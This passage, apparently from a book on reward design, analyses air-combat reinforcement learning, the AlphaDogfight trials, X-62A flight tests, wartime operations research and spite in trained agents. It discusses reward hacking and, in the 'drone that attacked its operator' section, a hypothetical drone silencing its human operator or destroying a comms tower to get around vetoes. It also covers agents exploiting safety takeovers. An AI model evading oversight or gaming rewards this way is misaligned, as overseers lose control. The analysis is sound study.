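The rewards for the result and for kills have λ = 1, but a crash earns the enemy nothing, so even the event rewards don't always add up to zero. Liu and colleagues also reward wins and kills and penalise defeats and deaths, but don't publish their sizes, so readers can't calculate λ.

Some researchers reward only the result. *Autonomous maneuver decision-making method based on reinforcement learning* describes self-play in which the only reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a defeat. The agent chooses its manoeuvres with a tree search, which tries out possible continuations before each move. The cooperative air combat paper adds the other terms to avoid the exploration problems that such a sparse reward often causes.

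### Rewarding a good position

The cooperative air combat paper and *DRG-MAPPO* use the same formula for position:

advantage = (1 − angle/π) × exp(−distance/range)

The angle, in radians, is between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, so π means the enemy is directly behind. The range is a constant that represents how far away the aircraft can usefully fight. Suppose an enemy is 30 degrees off the nose at half this range. The first factor is 1 − 30/180 = 0.83 and the second is exp(−0.5) = 0.61, so the aircraft receives a reward of about 0.51. If it turns straight toward the enemy, it receives 0.61.

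The formula doesn't include where the enemy is pointing. Here are three positions for aircraft A and B, all at half the range:

| Position | A's advantage | B's advantage | A's minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is directly behind B | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| A and B fly head-on at each other | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| A and B fly directly apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A receives the same reward for flying head-on at B as for following it, although B can shoot back only in the head-on case. Both aircraft score highly as they approach each other, so this part of the reward isn't zero-sum (its λ is 0), even though only one team can win the fight.

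Subtracting B's advantage from A's, as in the last column, would make the term zero-sum and favour the position behind B. But it would score a head-on approach the same as the two aircraft flying apart, just as the relative reward in the duel scored a double hit the same as a double miss. With λ = 2, the head-on approach would earn −0.61. *Light Aircraft Game* does penalise an aircraft when the enemy points at it. In the two papers that use the formula, the penalty for danger begins only when a missile is on its way.

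The total positional reward also depends on how often the agent receives it. The cooperative air combat paper gives the result a weight of 0.3, the positional advantage 0.4 and the missile penalty 0.3. The researchers chose these weights by experiment. A win adds 0.3 × 1000 = 300, while following an enemy at half the range adds 0.4 × 0.61 = 0.24 per step.

The fights last up to 15 minutes. With one step per second, following the enemy for the whole fight would earn about 218 before discounting, which is less than the bonus for a win. With a step every 0.4 seconds, the interval in *BVR Sim*'s benchmark scenarios, following the enemy would earn about 546. An agent would then have a reason to delay shooting, like the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover. The shorter step would change the balance between position and victory even if the designer kept the same weights. Potential-based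 shaping would remove this reason to delay.

### One aircraft for one aircraft

With rewards of +200 for a kill and −200 for being shot down, an aircraft that shoots down an enemy and is shot down itself receives a total of 0 from these terms, the same as if the two had never met. If the penalty for being shot down is 200λ, this exchange is worth 200 × (1 − λ), which is 100 at λ = 0.5 and −200 at λ = 2.

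Treating an even exchange, in which each side loses one aircraft, as equal to no fight might make sense in a tournament between identical aircraft, or in a war of attrition where both sides can replace their losses equally easily. But if the enemy is a bomber on its way to a city, losing one interceptor to stop it could be a great success, while no fight would be a disaster. If a piloted aircraft meets a cheap drone, an even exchange would be a bad result.

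These judgements can lead to different behaviour. Suppose stopping the bomber is worth five interceptors because of its target, so λ = 0.2, and the piloted aircraft is worth ten drones, so λ = 10. In the earlier duel with three policies, attacking is best at λ = 0.2 and withdrawing is best at λ = 10. At λ = 1, the best policy is to fight cautiously, which suits neither mission.

In other missions, shooting down the enemy has no value, so an agent gains nothing by sacrificing itself to do it. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, simulate an unarmed drone that has to reach an area without being detected by enemy aircraft that can shoot it down. Their measure of a good flight penalises long routes and passing too close to a threat. The drone completed 88% of its missions and was exposed to the enemy an average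 of 0.24 times per episode.

The effect of equal losses also depends on how many aircraft each side starts with. If three aircraft fight two and each side loses two, equal kill and loss rewards cancel, but the larger team wins because it has one aircraft left. In the two-against-two fights of the cooperative air combat paper and *DRG-MAPPO*, if each side loses one aircraft and the remaining two survive until time runs out, the result is a draw. Neither the result nor equal kill and loss rewards would then distinguish the exchange from no fight.

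The rule for ending an episode can completely hide an exchange in which each aircraft would have destroyed the other. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), an air combat episode ends when the agent shoots down its opponent, loses its own aircraft or runs out of time. A missile already on its way to the agent can't hit it after the episode has ended. If two aircraft would have shot each other down a second apart, the one whose missile arrived first could therefore be credited with a win and no loss.

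The paper counts an episode as a success if the agent shoots down the opponent. The best of the seven methods it compares succeeded in 94.8% of episodes in the easy scenario, 90.8% in the medium one and 76.8% in the hard one. Losing the aircraft and running out of time both count as failures, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent lost its aircraft in the remaining 23% of hard episodes.

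### Three ways to fly in AlphaDogfight

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs competed in one-on-one dogfights with simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the program that came second, which also beat an experienced F-16 pilot.

An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it within a narrow cone in front of the nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when it had no health left or flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

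The simulator's own reward counted only the damage an agent dealt, so its λ was 0, and beginners would rarely have earned any. Pope and colleagues therefore designed more detailed rewards and used them to train three separate policies. All three received a reward for aiming at the opponent and penalties for being aimed at and for flying too low. They differed in the other terms and in how the rewards for aiming changed with distance:

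| Policy | What its reward emphasised | How it flew |
|---|---|---|
| Control Zone | Getting behind the opponent and closing in from there | Looked for a position that the opponent couldn't easily turn to its own advantage |
| Aggressive Shooter | Aiming from close up | Attacked from any side, including head-on, and took damaging shots that could leave it open to a counterattack |
| Conservative Shooter | Aiming, with the same weight at all distances | Tried to keep the opponent in its sights even when it did little damage, and evaded distant attacks as much as close ones |

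The Control Zone policy's positional reward differs from the advantage formula in how it treats a head-on approach. An aircraft directly behind its opponent and pointing at it receives about 1, while the opponent receives about −1. Both receive about −1 if they fly head-on at each other and about 0 if they fly directly apart, so this term favours flying apart over meeting head-on. The two shooter policies were penalised only for pointing away from the opponent, whichever way the opponent was facing, so they had less reason to avoid a head-on attack.

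A fourth network, the selector, chose between the three policies ten times a second. Pope and colleagues trained the policies first and then kept them fixed, so the selector only had to learn when to use each one. Its reward was mainly the terms for aiming and being aimed at, each with a weight of 5. It also included a smaller penalty for pointing away from the opponent and another for flying too low.

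The selector used the three policies in different proportions against different opponents. Against every opponent, it won at least as often as the best single policy, and against many it won significantly more often. In one recorded fight, it started in a good position, closed in, overshot once and then kept the opponent in its sights until it won.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) divides the task similarly. Each of its two types of aircraft has one policy for fighting and another for escaping, and a commander network chooses between them. A designer can therefore reward attack and escape separately, but the commander's reward still has to determine when escaping is worth more than a chance of a kill.

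### Why the program lost the final

In the AlphaDogfight final, Pope and colleagues' program faced an aggressive and very accurate opponent from Heron Systems. Most fights ended in the first head-on exchange, often with the winner nearly out of health. Pope and colleagues' program scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it seemed to stop attacking and start manoeuvring for the next exchange, while its opponent kept attacking.

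Pope and colleagues suspect that their training caused this. When training the shooter policies, they gave both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last long enough to learn from. In a longer fight, an agent gains more by preparing for the next exchange. The program also couldn't observe the opponent's health and received no reward based on it, so it couldn't learn when one more shot would finish the fight.

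The published reward formulas suggest another possible cause. The reward for aiming at the opponent falls steeply below about 1,000 feet, but the penalty for being aimed at doesn't fall until about 400 feet. For two aircraft pointing straight at each other, the selector's formulas give these values:

| Distance in feet | Damage per second | Reward for aiming | Penalty for being aimed at | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
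| 1,500 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 900 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 56 |

The two weights of 5 suggest that λ = 1, but at 800 feet the penalty is 56 times the reward. An agent trained with these rewards should break off a head-on attack at about the distance where Pope and colleagues saw theirs do so, even though the simulator's damage is still increasing as it closes in. They don't discuss this explanation. Testing it would require retraining their agent with an aiming reward that continues down to 500 feet.

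Breaking off might still be right for a real aircraft. Pope and colleagues suggest that their program could suit situations where survival matters most and aggressive head-on attacks are not feasible. But under the competition's rules, a winner with almost no health left scored the same as an undamaged one.

### Which terms make a difference?

To find out what a reward term contributes, researchers can remove it, train the agent again and compare the results. This is called an ablation. Pope and colleagues didn't set out to run one, but they trained 13 versions of their program and tested each in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. Adding up the results for three versions gives a rough comparison:

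| Version | Selector's reward | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Aiming and being aimed at | 150 | 59 | 91 |
| 9b | The same, with penalties for pointing away and flying low | 191 | 57 | 52 |
| 11b | The same as 9b | 184 | 58 | 58 |

Without the two extra penalties, the program won less often but lost hardly any more often, because many wins became draws. The penalty for pointing away probably explains most of this. It applies at every step until the fight ends, so an agent that never gets its opponent in its sights keeps losing reward. Without that penalty, the agent loses no reward in a long fight where neither aircraft gets a shot. The penalty for flying low made little visible difference. Versions 10 and 11b each lost only three fights by flying too low, and version 9b lost none.

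Other differences between the versions complicate the comparison. Version 10's Control Zone policy had trained for four weeks and 9b's for three. Version 11b used the same policies as version 10, but its selector trained with a different mix of starting positions. Pope and colleagues trained each version only once, and they chose 9b for the competition because it did best in these tests, so its results probably overstate how good it is. Small differences in training can matter too. An earlier copy of 9b with one day less training won 185 fights and lost 69.

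The comparison also does not test λ, because all three versions kept the rewards for aiming and the penalties for being aimed at. It does show that a term that doesn't depend on the opponent's success can turn draws into wins.

The more recent papers provide less evidence about individual rewards. The ablations in the cooperative air combat paper and *DRG-MAPPO* remove parts of the learning method but leave the reward unchanged. *Light Aircraft Game* compares two learning algorithms under the same rewards. *BVR Sim* can display how much each term contributes, but the paper that introduces it doesn't report results with a term switched off. So none of the four shows how a missile penalty or a different λ would affect the number of wins and losses.

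*Light Aircraft Game* also reports average rewards instead of win rates. In the missile fights against a standard opponent, one algorithm averaged 1,090 and the other 468. Shooting down both enemy aircraft is worth 400, so the higher figure must include other rewards or count some kills for both teammates, and it doesn't show how often the team won.

### How much depends on the opponent

One reward's advantage over another can also depend on the opponent. Pope and colleagues' Conservative Shooter won an average of 28 out of 100 fights against the two most aggressive versions of the full program, compared with 19 for the Aggressive Shooter. Against the three most defensive versions, both won 22.

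Training against scripted opponents also risks overfitting, in which an agent learns only one program's habits. In the cooperative air combat paper, agents normally train against a growing collection of earlier policies, chosen to match the agents' current ability. Agents trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty had a high win rate, which the researchers attribute mainly to overfitting. The full method still measures each opponent's difficulty by that opponent's win rate against a single rule-based program from the researchers' own laboratory.

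Liu and colleagues report a peak win rate of 87% during training. Their finished agents had a lower average win rate, 69.9%, against agents trained by other methods, with 200 fights for each pair. The second figure better indicates how the agents would do against an unfamiliar opponent, although all the agents had trained in the same simulator.

In *BVR Sim*, the win rate varied widely between aircraft even though the reward and the opponent stayed the same. A policy trained on the F-16 fought one rule-based opponent in five types of aircraft, 960 times in each. It won 53% of its fights in the F-16, 80% in the F-22 and 22% in the F/A-18. A separate controller turned the policy's commands into movements suited to each aircraft. When every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings, the win rate in the F-22 fell to 0%. An ablation carried out in only one aircraft could therefore mislead about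 a reward term's effect in another.

*BVR Sim* also has several scripted opponents, including aggressive ones, ones that keep their distance and ones modelled on mutually assured destruction. The last kind could help test the penalty weight, λ. If an opponent can always force an even exchange, an agent with λ below 1 should accept it and an agent with λ above 1 should stay away. At λ = 1, the event rewards would not favour either choice, so a small positional bonus for flying towards the enemy could determine whether both aircraft were destroyed.

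## How far is a simulated victory from a military objective?

Early in the Second World War, German and Italian aircraft damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British fitted some ships with anti-aircraft guns, but the crews had little training and rarely hit anything. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, a textbook based on wartime work for the US Navy, report that the enemy lost an aircraft in only about 4% of attacks. Other units needed the guns, and the argument over whether to install more lasted nearly a year.

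Analysts then asked whether a ship that fired its guns was more likely to stay afloat. Naval Gazing's article *OR in the Atlantic* reports that, in level bombing attacks, ships that fired had a 10% chance of sinking, compared with 25% for the others. This agrees with Morse and Kimball, who put the improvement at a factor of more than two. Although the gunners were missing the aircraft, their fire was spoiling the bombers' aim.

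The two questions correspond to different values of the penalty weight, λ. Suppose that supplying the guns costs as much, per 100 attacks, as shooting down ten bombers is worth. That cost is invented, but the other figures are the wartime ones:

| Per 100 attacks | Bombers shot down | Ships sunk | Cost of guns | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships fire | 4 | 10 | 10 | −6 | −16 |
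| Ships have no guns | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | −25 |

At λ = 0, only bombers count, and the guns are a waste. They become worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.4, and a merchant ship with its cargo was surely worth more than 0.4 of a bomber.

The figures may overstate how much the guns helped, because a crew taken by surprise may never have fired, and surprise would also have made the ship easier to hit. Still, the first verdict was wrong mainly because it was based on the wrong measure.

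### Two gaps

The wartime figures came from real attacks, so a faulty simulation could not have caused the first verdict. An agent trained in a simulator can fail to do what its designer wanted for two separate reasons. The simulator may misrepresent the world, for example by giving an aircraft better sensors than any real one has, or the reward may misrepresent the aim, as the count of bombers did.

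A perfect simulator would close only the first gap. It would predict exactly how many bombers the guns would hit and how many ships would sink, but the designer would still have to decide how much each number mattered.

Military analysts call such a number a measure of effectiveness, and they have often chosen badly. Attacks on large and small convoys sank about the same number of ships, so large convoys lost a smaller share of theirs. The share mattered because the aim was to get ships across the Atlantic, but counting the ships sunk made large convoys seem no safer. Raisbeck (1979), in *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, describes similar errors, most of them his own. He concludes that he and many others had gone wrong more often by putting too little effort into choosing the measure than by putting in too much. *Critique of Air Defense Measures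 of Effectiveness* makes a similar criticism of air defence studies, judging their measures by whether the defence accomplishes its mission.

Even the right measure can lead to a bad purchase if it leaves out costs. Morse and Kimball also describe nets that merchant ships hung over their sides to stop torpedoes. The nets saved the equivalent of about three and a half ships with their cargoes, but the Allies had spent roughly twice that value fitting them to 590 ships, not counting maintenance.

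### The AlphaDogfight match

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 closed neither gap. Heron Systems' program, Falco, won the tournament and then fought a human pilot in five simulated dogfights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the result as 5–0 to Falco. The pilot, identified only by his call sign, Banger, was an F-16 instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

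Falco won through head-on attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. It shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times. The article reports that Banger, who had watched those fights, tried to evade the attacks but never fired a shot.

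Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the match, lists several ways the fights differed from real ones. Falco received exact information about the state of both aircraft, while a pilot has to rely on eyesight and instruments. Damage came from the cone in front of each aircraft's nose and not from bullets, so Falco never had to learn when to fire.

Some of the differences favoured Banger. He sat in a chair and felt none of the acceleration that hard turns produce. He could also change tactics between fights, while the organisers didn't allow the programs to learn during the event. In the last fight he took Falco down to the minimum altitude. This was sensible, because Heron's earlier agents had flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had since trained Falco to avoid this mistake.

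Critics mainly objected to the head-on attacks. American pilots practising against each other may not pass within 500 feet or take shots from nearly head-on. The simulation had neither rule, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger argued that years of following such rules had given him habits that Falco could exploit.

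The rules wouldn't apply in a real war, though, and Banger himself said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at an enemy. Falco's tactic is reasonable for winning a war in which uncrewed aircraft are cheap but terrible for training with colleagues, so whether it was a flaw depends on what the designer wanted.

A better simulator could add sensor errors, bullets and the risk of collision, but it would still lack the 500-foot rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that head-on attacks win 80% of fights, lose 18% and end in a collision 2% of the time, while keeping a distance wins half and loses half. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a collision, head-on attacks average 0.6 and keeping a distance averages 0. An agent trained on this reward would attack head-on even if the simulator modeled every collision correctly, and an air force that flew 100 such practice fights would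 expect two collisions.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

The simulated agents hadn't yet learned to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). DARPA had to deal with those guidelines before it could let a program fight near a human pilot.

The tests used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. DARPA (2023) says that the agents came from three companies and a university laboratory, and that a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. Over two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot.

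The agents had to meet safety and ethical requirements, according to a Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. The safety requirements covered the aircraft's flight limits and collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The update also lists what it calls ethical requirements: combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

The update says that the team trained and tested the agents for compliance, which could describe several methods:

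| How the designer adds a rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Subtract reward for each violation | The agent breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty |
| Block the forbidden action or take over control | The agent learns to use the takeover to its own advantage |
| Reject agents that break the rule in tests | An agent breaks it in a situation that nobody tested |

The second problem depends on how the designer scores a takeover. If a takeover ends a training fight with a reward of 0, an agent that is about to lose has a reason to cause one, much as the Pommerman agents may have hidden to get a draw.

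DARPA and the Air Force used safeguards and flight tests in addition to training. The X-62A has a safety trip system, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says its design let researchers change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. An official quoted in the same account said it was critical to fly the agents to check how live flight differed from the simulator. The safety pilots had an on/off switch, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over.

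The team also increased the difficulty gradually. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the agents began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, four times the minimum distance in the training rules.

DARPA says the agents broke none of the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. That is encouraging, but Edwards gives a total of only 21 flights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says that these came before the dogfights. An agent that broke a rule on 13% of its flights would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 21 flights without a violation, so a much rarer fault could easily have escaped notice.

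The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, declined to say who won the dogfights because the results were classified, and added that the question didn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing (Breaking Defense, 2024). His answer makes sense for a programme meant to show that pilots can trust an AI to fly a fighter. But without the results, outsiders can't tell how much the training rules reduced an agent's ability to win. They know that Falco won without the rules and that later agents followed them, but not whether those later agents could still win.

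### Flight tests since then

In May 2024 the X-62A carried the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight was more a public show of confidence than a new test of what the agents could do.

Tests in 2026 bear more directly on the simulator gap. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. Falco, by contrast, had exact information about its opponent, and Lockheed Martin says that earlier flight tests had used simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. El Cronista's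 *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* dates the flights to April.

Air forces intercept aircraft to identify them, escort them or warn them off, as well as to attack them, so an agent can be good at intercepting aircraft whatever its commanders decide to do next.

In July 2026 an AI agent flew an F-16 from the ordinary fleet for the first time, under VENOM, a joint DARPA and Air Force programme. DARPA (2026) presents this as progress from the one-of-a-kind X-62A towards testing on standard aircraft. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that a test pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The next stage will test several agents in live flights, to prepare for human pilots directing teams of uncrewed aircraft.

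These tests narrow the first gap by showing that agents can control real aircraft and use real sensors, which many sceptics of the 2020 match had reason to doubt. They provide much less evidence about the second gap, because a test range has no civilians to protect or war to end.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about the second gap describes a simulated drone test that never took place. It comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. According to the Society's summary of the talk, quoted in Willison (2023), the drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each one. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as obstacles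 and attacked the operator.

PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* recounts the second part of the story, in which the drone's trainers taught it not to kill the operator, so it instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

The Air Force said the remarks had been "taken out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*. On 2 June the Society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that he also told the Society the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to in order to see the point.

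So the story is no evidence that any drone has learned this, or about how often one would. It can still be a valid argument about a reward. Suppose there are ten sites, the operator would approve attacks on six, and the drone gets 1 for each site it destroys. What the drone should do depends on a detail that the story leaves out, namely what happens when it hears nothing from the operator:

| What the drone does | It may fire unless told not to | It may fire only with approval |
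|---|---|---|
| Obeys every decision | 6 | 6 |
| Silences the operator at the start | 10 | 0 |

If silence counts as permission, the reward favours silencing the operator. A drone penalised for killing the operator could destroy the tower instead, and one penalised for that too might jam the radio. If silence counts as refusal, none of these actions helps the drone. A designer could therefore fix this particular fault by changing how silence is treated, without changing the reward, although the fix wouldn't stop a drone that could forge an approval.

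A real agent would also have to discover the tactic. The simulation would need to include the operator and the tower, let the drone attack them, and give it enough practice to learn that attacking them increased its reward. The StarCraft agents that ran out of the controlled area are better evidence that agents discover such tactics, because somebody actually trained them.

### What a reward for kills leaves out

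The operator in the story presumably had reasons for refusing, and the drone's reward included none of them. Here are some aims that a reward for kills or wins would miss, with examples from air combat:

| Aim | A case the reward gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Protecting others | A fighter abandons the transport it is escorting to chase an enemy |
| Holding fire | An unidentified aircraft turns out to be an airliner |
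| Accepting surrender | An enemy crew gives up and follows instructions to land |
| Proportionality | A bomber's wreckage would fall on a crowded town |
| Avoiding escalation | Shooting down a spy plane turns a border incident into a war |
| Political purpose | Further victories would wreck a ceasefire that the government wants |

Some of these are easy to add. For example, a designer can subtract reward when the transport goes down. A reader commenting on the Aviation Week article suggested rewarding uncrewed aircraft when the human pilot survives, so that they would block an incoming missile if necessary.

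Deterrence is harder to reward, because when it works there are no sinkings to count. Morse and Kimball describe Allied aircraft that patrolled the Strait of Gibraltar with a magnetic detector for finding submerged submarines. They helped to sink three German submarines within a few months, and then no others tried to enter the Mediterranean for more than six months. A reward for sinkings would have rewarded the patrol in those first months but not in the next six, when it was keeping every submarine out. An agent trained on that reward would score higher by leaving the strait open often enough to tempt more submarines in. The StarCraft agents did something similar when they let enemy shields recover.

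The wartime analysts avoided this problem by counting ships saved. In late 1942, 100 flights to protect convoys under threat saved about 30 ships. The same number of flights saved four or five ships when the aircraft hunted submarines in the Bay of Biscay, and about one when they bombed submarine bases. To compare the three, the analysts had to estimate how many more ships the submarines would have sunk if they hadn't been destroyed or delayed. A simulation that ended with each attack couldn't have supplied that estimate.

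#### Rules that a penalty can't express

International law adds a different difficulty, because some of its rules are prohibitions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender or who are parachuting from an aircraft in distress, regardless of the military value of killing them. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

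An agent penalized for a type of attack may still make it if the attack is valuable enough. Suppose a simulator covers a whole campaign, so that a pilot who parachutes to safety can fly again and score an average of 3 more points for the enemy. If the agent loses λ for each enemy point, killing the pilot is worth 3λ to it. If the designer subtracts 5 for attacking a parachutist, the agent should hold fire at λ = 1, where the kill is worth only 3, and shoot at λ = 2, where it is worth 6.

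In this case a more realistic simulator makes the agent's behaviour worse. The agent would have no reason to shoot the pilot if the simulation ended when the aircraft went down, but it would have one if the simulator correctly predicted that the pilot would return. A larger λ would strengthen that reason.

Proportionality seems easier to express as a formula. The protocol prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A designer could subtract a weighted count of civilian casualties from the value of the target, but would have to assign numbers to both the weight and the value. The value of a target also changes during a war. A bridge may be vital the day before an army crosses it and have little military value a week later. A simulator of a single attack does not include the army whose movements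 determine the bridge's value.

Escalation and political purpose are even harder for the code to measure, because their effects come after the fight and depend on what governments decide. The same shot might be the right choice during a war but disastrous a day before the war would otherwise have started, even though the two fights would look identical in the simulator.

### Leaving those aims to someone else

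One reply is that a combat reward doesn't need to include any of this. Morse and Kimball thought the same about their own calculations. They wrote that politics, morale and tradition are often important but impossible to express in numbers, and that the commander had to add them before deciding. The analyst's job was to supply the numbers and point out what they didn't cover.

For a combat agent, this means that it learns to fly and fight from the reward, while other parts of the system determine whether it may do so. Software can block the release of a weapon outside an approved zone, and a person can choose the targets. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, took this approach by requiring that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

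The agent can't trade a prohibition outside the reward against points. If the software never allows a shot at a parachutist, changing λ can't make the agent take one. But the software must still recognise a parachutist, and it can get that wrong whatever the reward is. The agent can also get round a limit that covers too little, like the drone that spared the operator and destroyed the tower.

Human authority is only useful if the person has time to use it. In the X-62A's nose-to-nose attacks, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second. Nobody can weigh proportionality in a second, so the commander has to do it earlier, when deciding whether to send the aircraft and what it may attack. An agent that learns to fight at close range because doing so earns more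 reward can therefore reduce the time available for human judgement, even if it obeys every order.

The other reply is that some tasks are narrow enough for a simple reward. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the trials, told Aviation Week that DARPA chose dogfighting because it is a "closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn well. He thought machines were still far from making the strategic decisions around it. DARPA planned for the machine to do the flying while the pilot managed the battle. An agent that only flies may need no more than a reward for reaching a good position, as in the 2026 intercepts.

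Defending a ship against missiles is another candidate. A missile has no crew to surrender, and the defender's aim of keeping the ship afloat is close to something the code can measure. The designer would still have to reward the ship's survival, not the number of missiles destroyed, to avoid repeating the mistake about the merchant ships' guns. But an agent rewarded only for that would have no reason to spare a friendly aircraft that came too close. The designer could put friendly aircraft into the simulation and subtract reward for hitting them, or let the crew decide which targets the weapon may engage.

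## Does training against opponents make a system want others to fail?

Every agent described so far harms its opponent because doing so increases its own reward. In the sabotage game, an agent with a penalty weight (λ) of 1 learns to sabotage, and it should learn to stop if the designer retrains it at λ = 0. A spiteful agent would keep harming its opponent even when this did not increase its reward.

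Most of these agents couldn't show whether they want others to fail outside the game. A Pong network can only move a paddle and serve, so it can't harm anybody in another setting. The question matters more for language models, because a developer can train one on competitive games and a customer can then use it to negotiate a contract.

Harmful behaviour in a new setting could also be a habit. After training, an agent usually receives no more rewards but keeps taking the kinds of action that training reinforced. A model that learned to sabotage might do it again in a similar-looking game, even if the sabotage serves no goal. An agent that wants its rival to fail, however, should look for another way to bring that about when it can no longer use sabotage, and should accept some loss to do so.

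### How training could select for spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This covers a general wish to harm others, a wish for revenge, and hostility towards a particular group. All three work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how powerful AI could cause suffering on a vast scale.

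They worry about spite partly because a spiteful agent has less to lose from conflict. Suppose two agents can split 10 points equally or fight, and a fight destroys 4 points and gives the remaining 6 to a random winner. An agent that cares only about its own points expects 5 from the split and 3 from the fight, so it loses 2 by fighting. If it also minds the other's success, with λ = 0.5 now describing its preferences rather than its reward, it values the split at 2.5 and the fight at 1.5, so it loses only 1 by fighting. Above λ = 1, it prefers to fight.

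Selecting agents by relative performance is a direct way to produce one that wants others to fail. A training process that keeps whichever agent scores highest in its group will keep the lone saboteur in the two-player sabotage game, because the saboteur ends up ahead of its victim. A process that kept only agents with at least 3 points would reject it. Under the first process, an agent that simply wanted others to score badly would do well without working out in each game why harming them helps it.

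But an agent that only wanted to survive, and worked out each time that harm would help, would behave the same way, and training would reward both equally. So spite is a possible result of competition, but the argument doesn't show that it is the more likely one. In a game with one winner and no draws, removing the penalty from the reward formula wouldn't remove the pressure, because the best policy is the same at every λ.

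Macé and colleagues also describe spite as a commitment device. In the example above, a self-interested agent expects 3 points from a fight, so it should accept any offer of more than 3. An agent with λ = 0.5 should hold out for about 4.3, so an opponent that knows this has to offer more. As with the managers paid for relative profit, this helps only if the opponent knows about it. If the opponent doesn't know and offers 3.5, the two end up fighting.

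Systems could also learn spite from people. If a model is trained to imitate human behaviour, its training data may include many examples of people retaliating when they gain nothing by it, and a preference for retaliation would reproduce that behaviour well.

The last route is faulty generalisation. People take revenge in economic games even when they know they will never meet the other player again, so the revenge can't deter that player. They may do this because a tendency that evolved for deterrence now operates where it has no use. Something similar could happen to agents that threaten severe punishment during training. If the threat always works, the agents never carry it out, so training never corrects a punishment that is far too harsh.

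### Remedies and doubts

Several proposed remedies change what training selects for. Developers could choose between candidate models by absolute performance, give agents some reward for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there. They could also filter spiteful examples out of the training data.

Switching to rewards for absolute performance changes nothing in a game like chess, so Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They make an exception for safety methods that depend on opposition, such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides.

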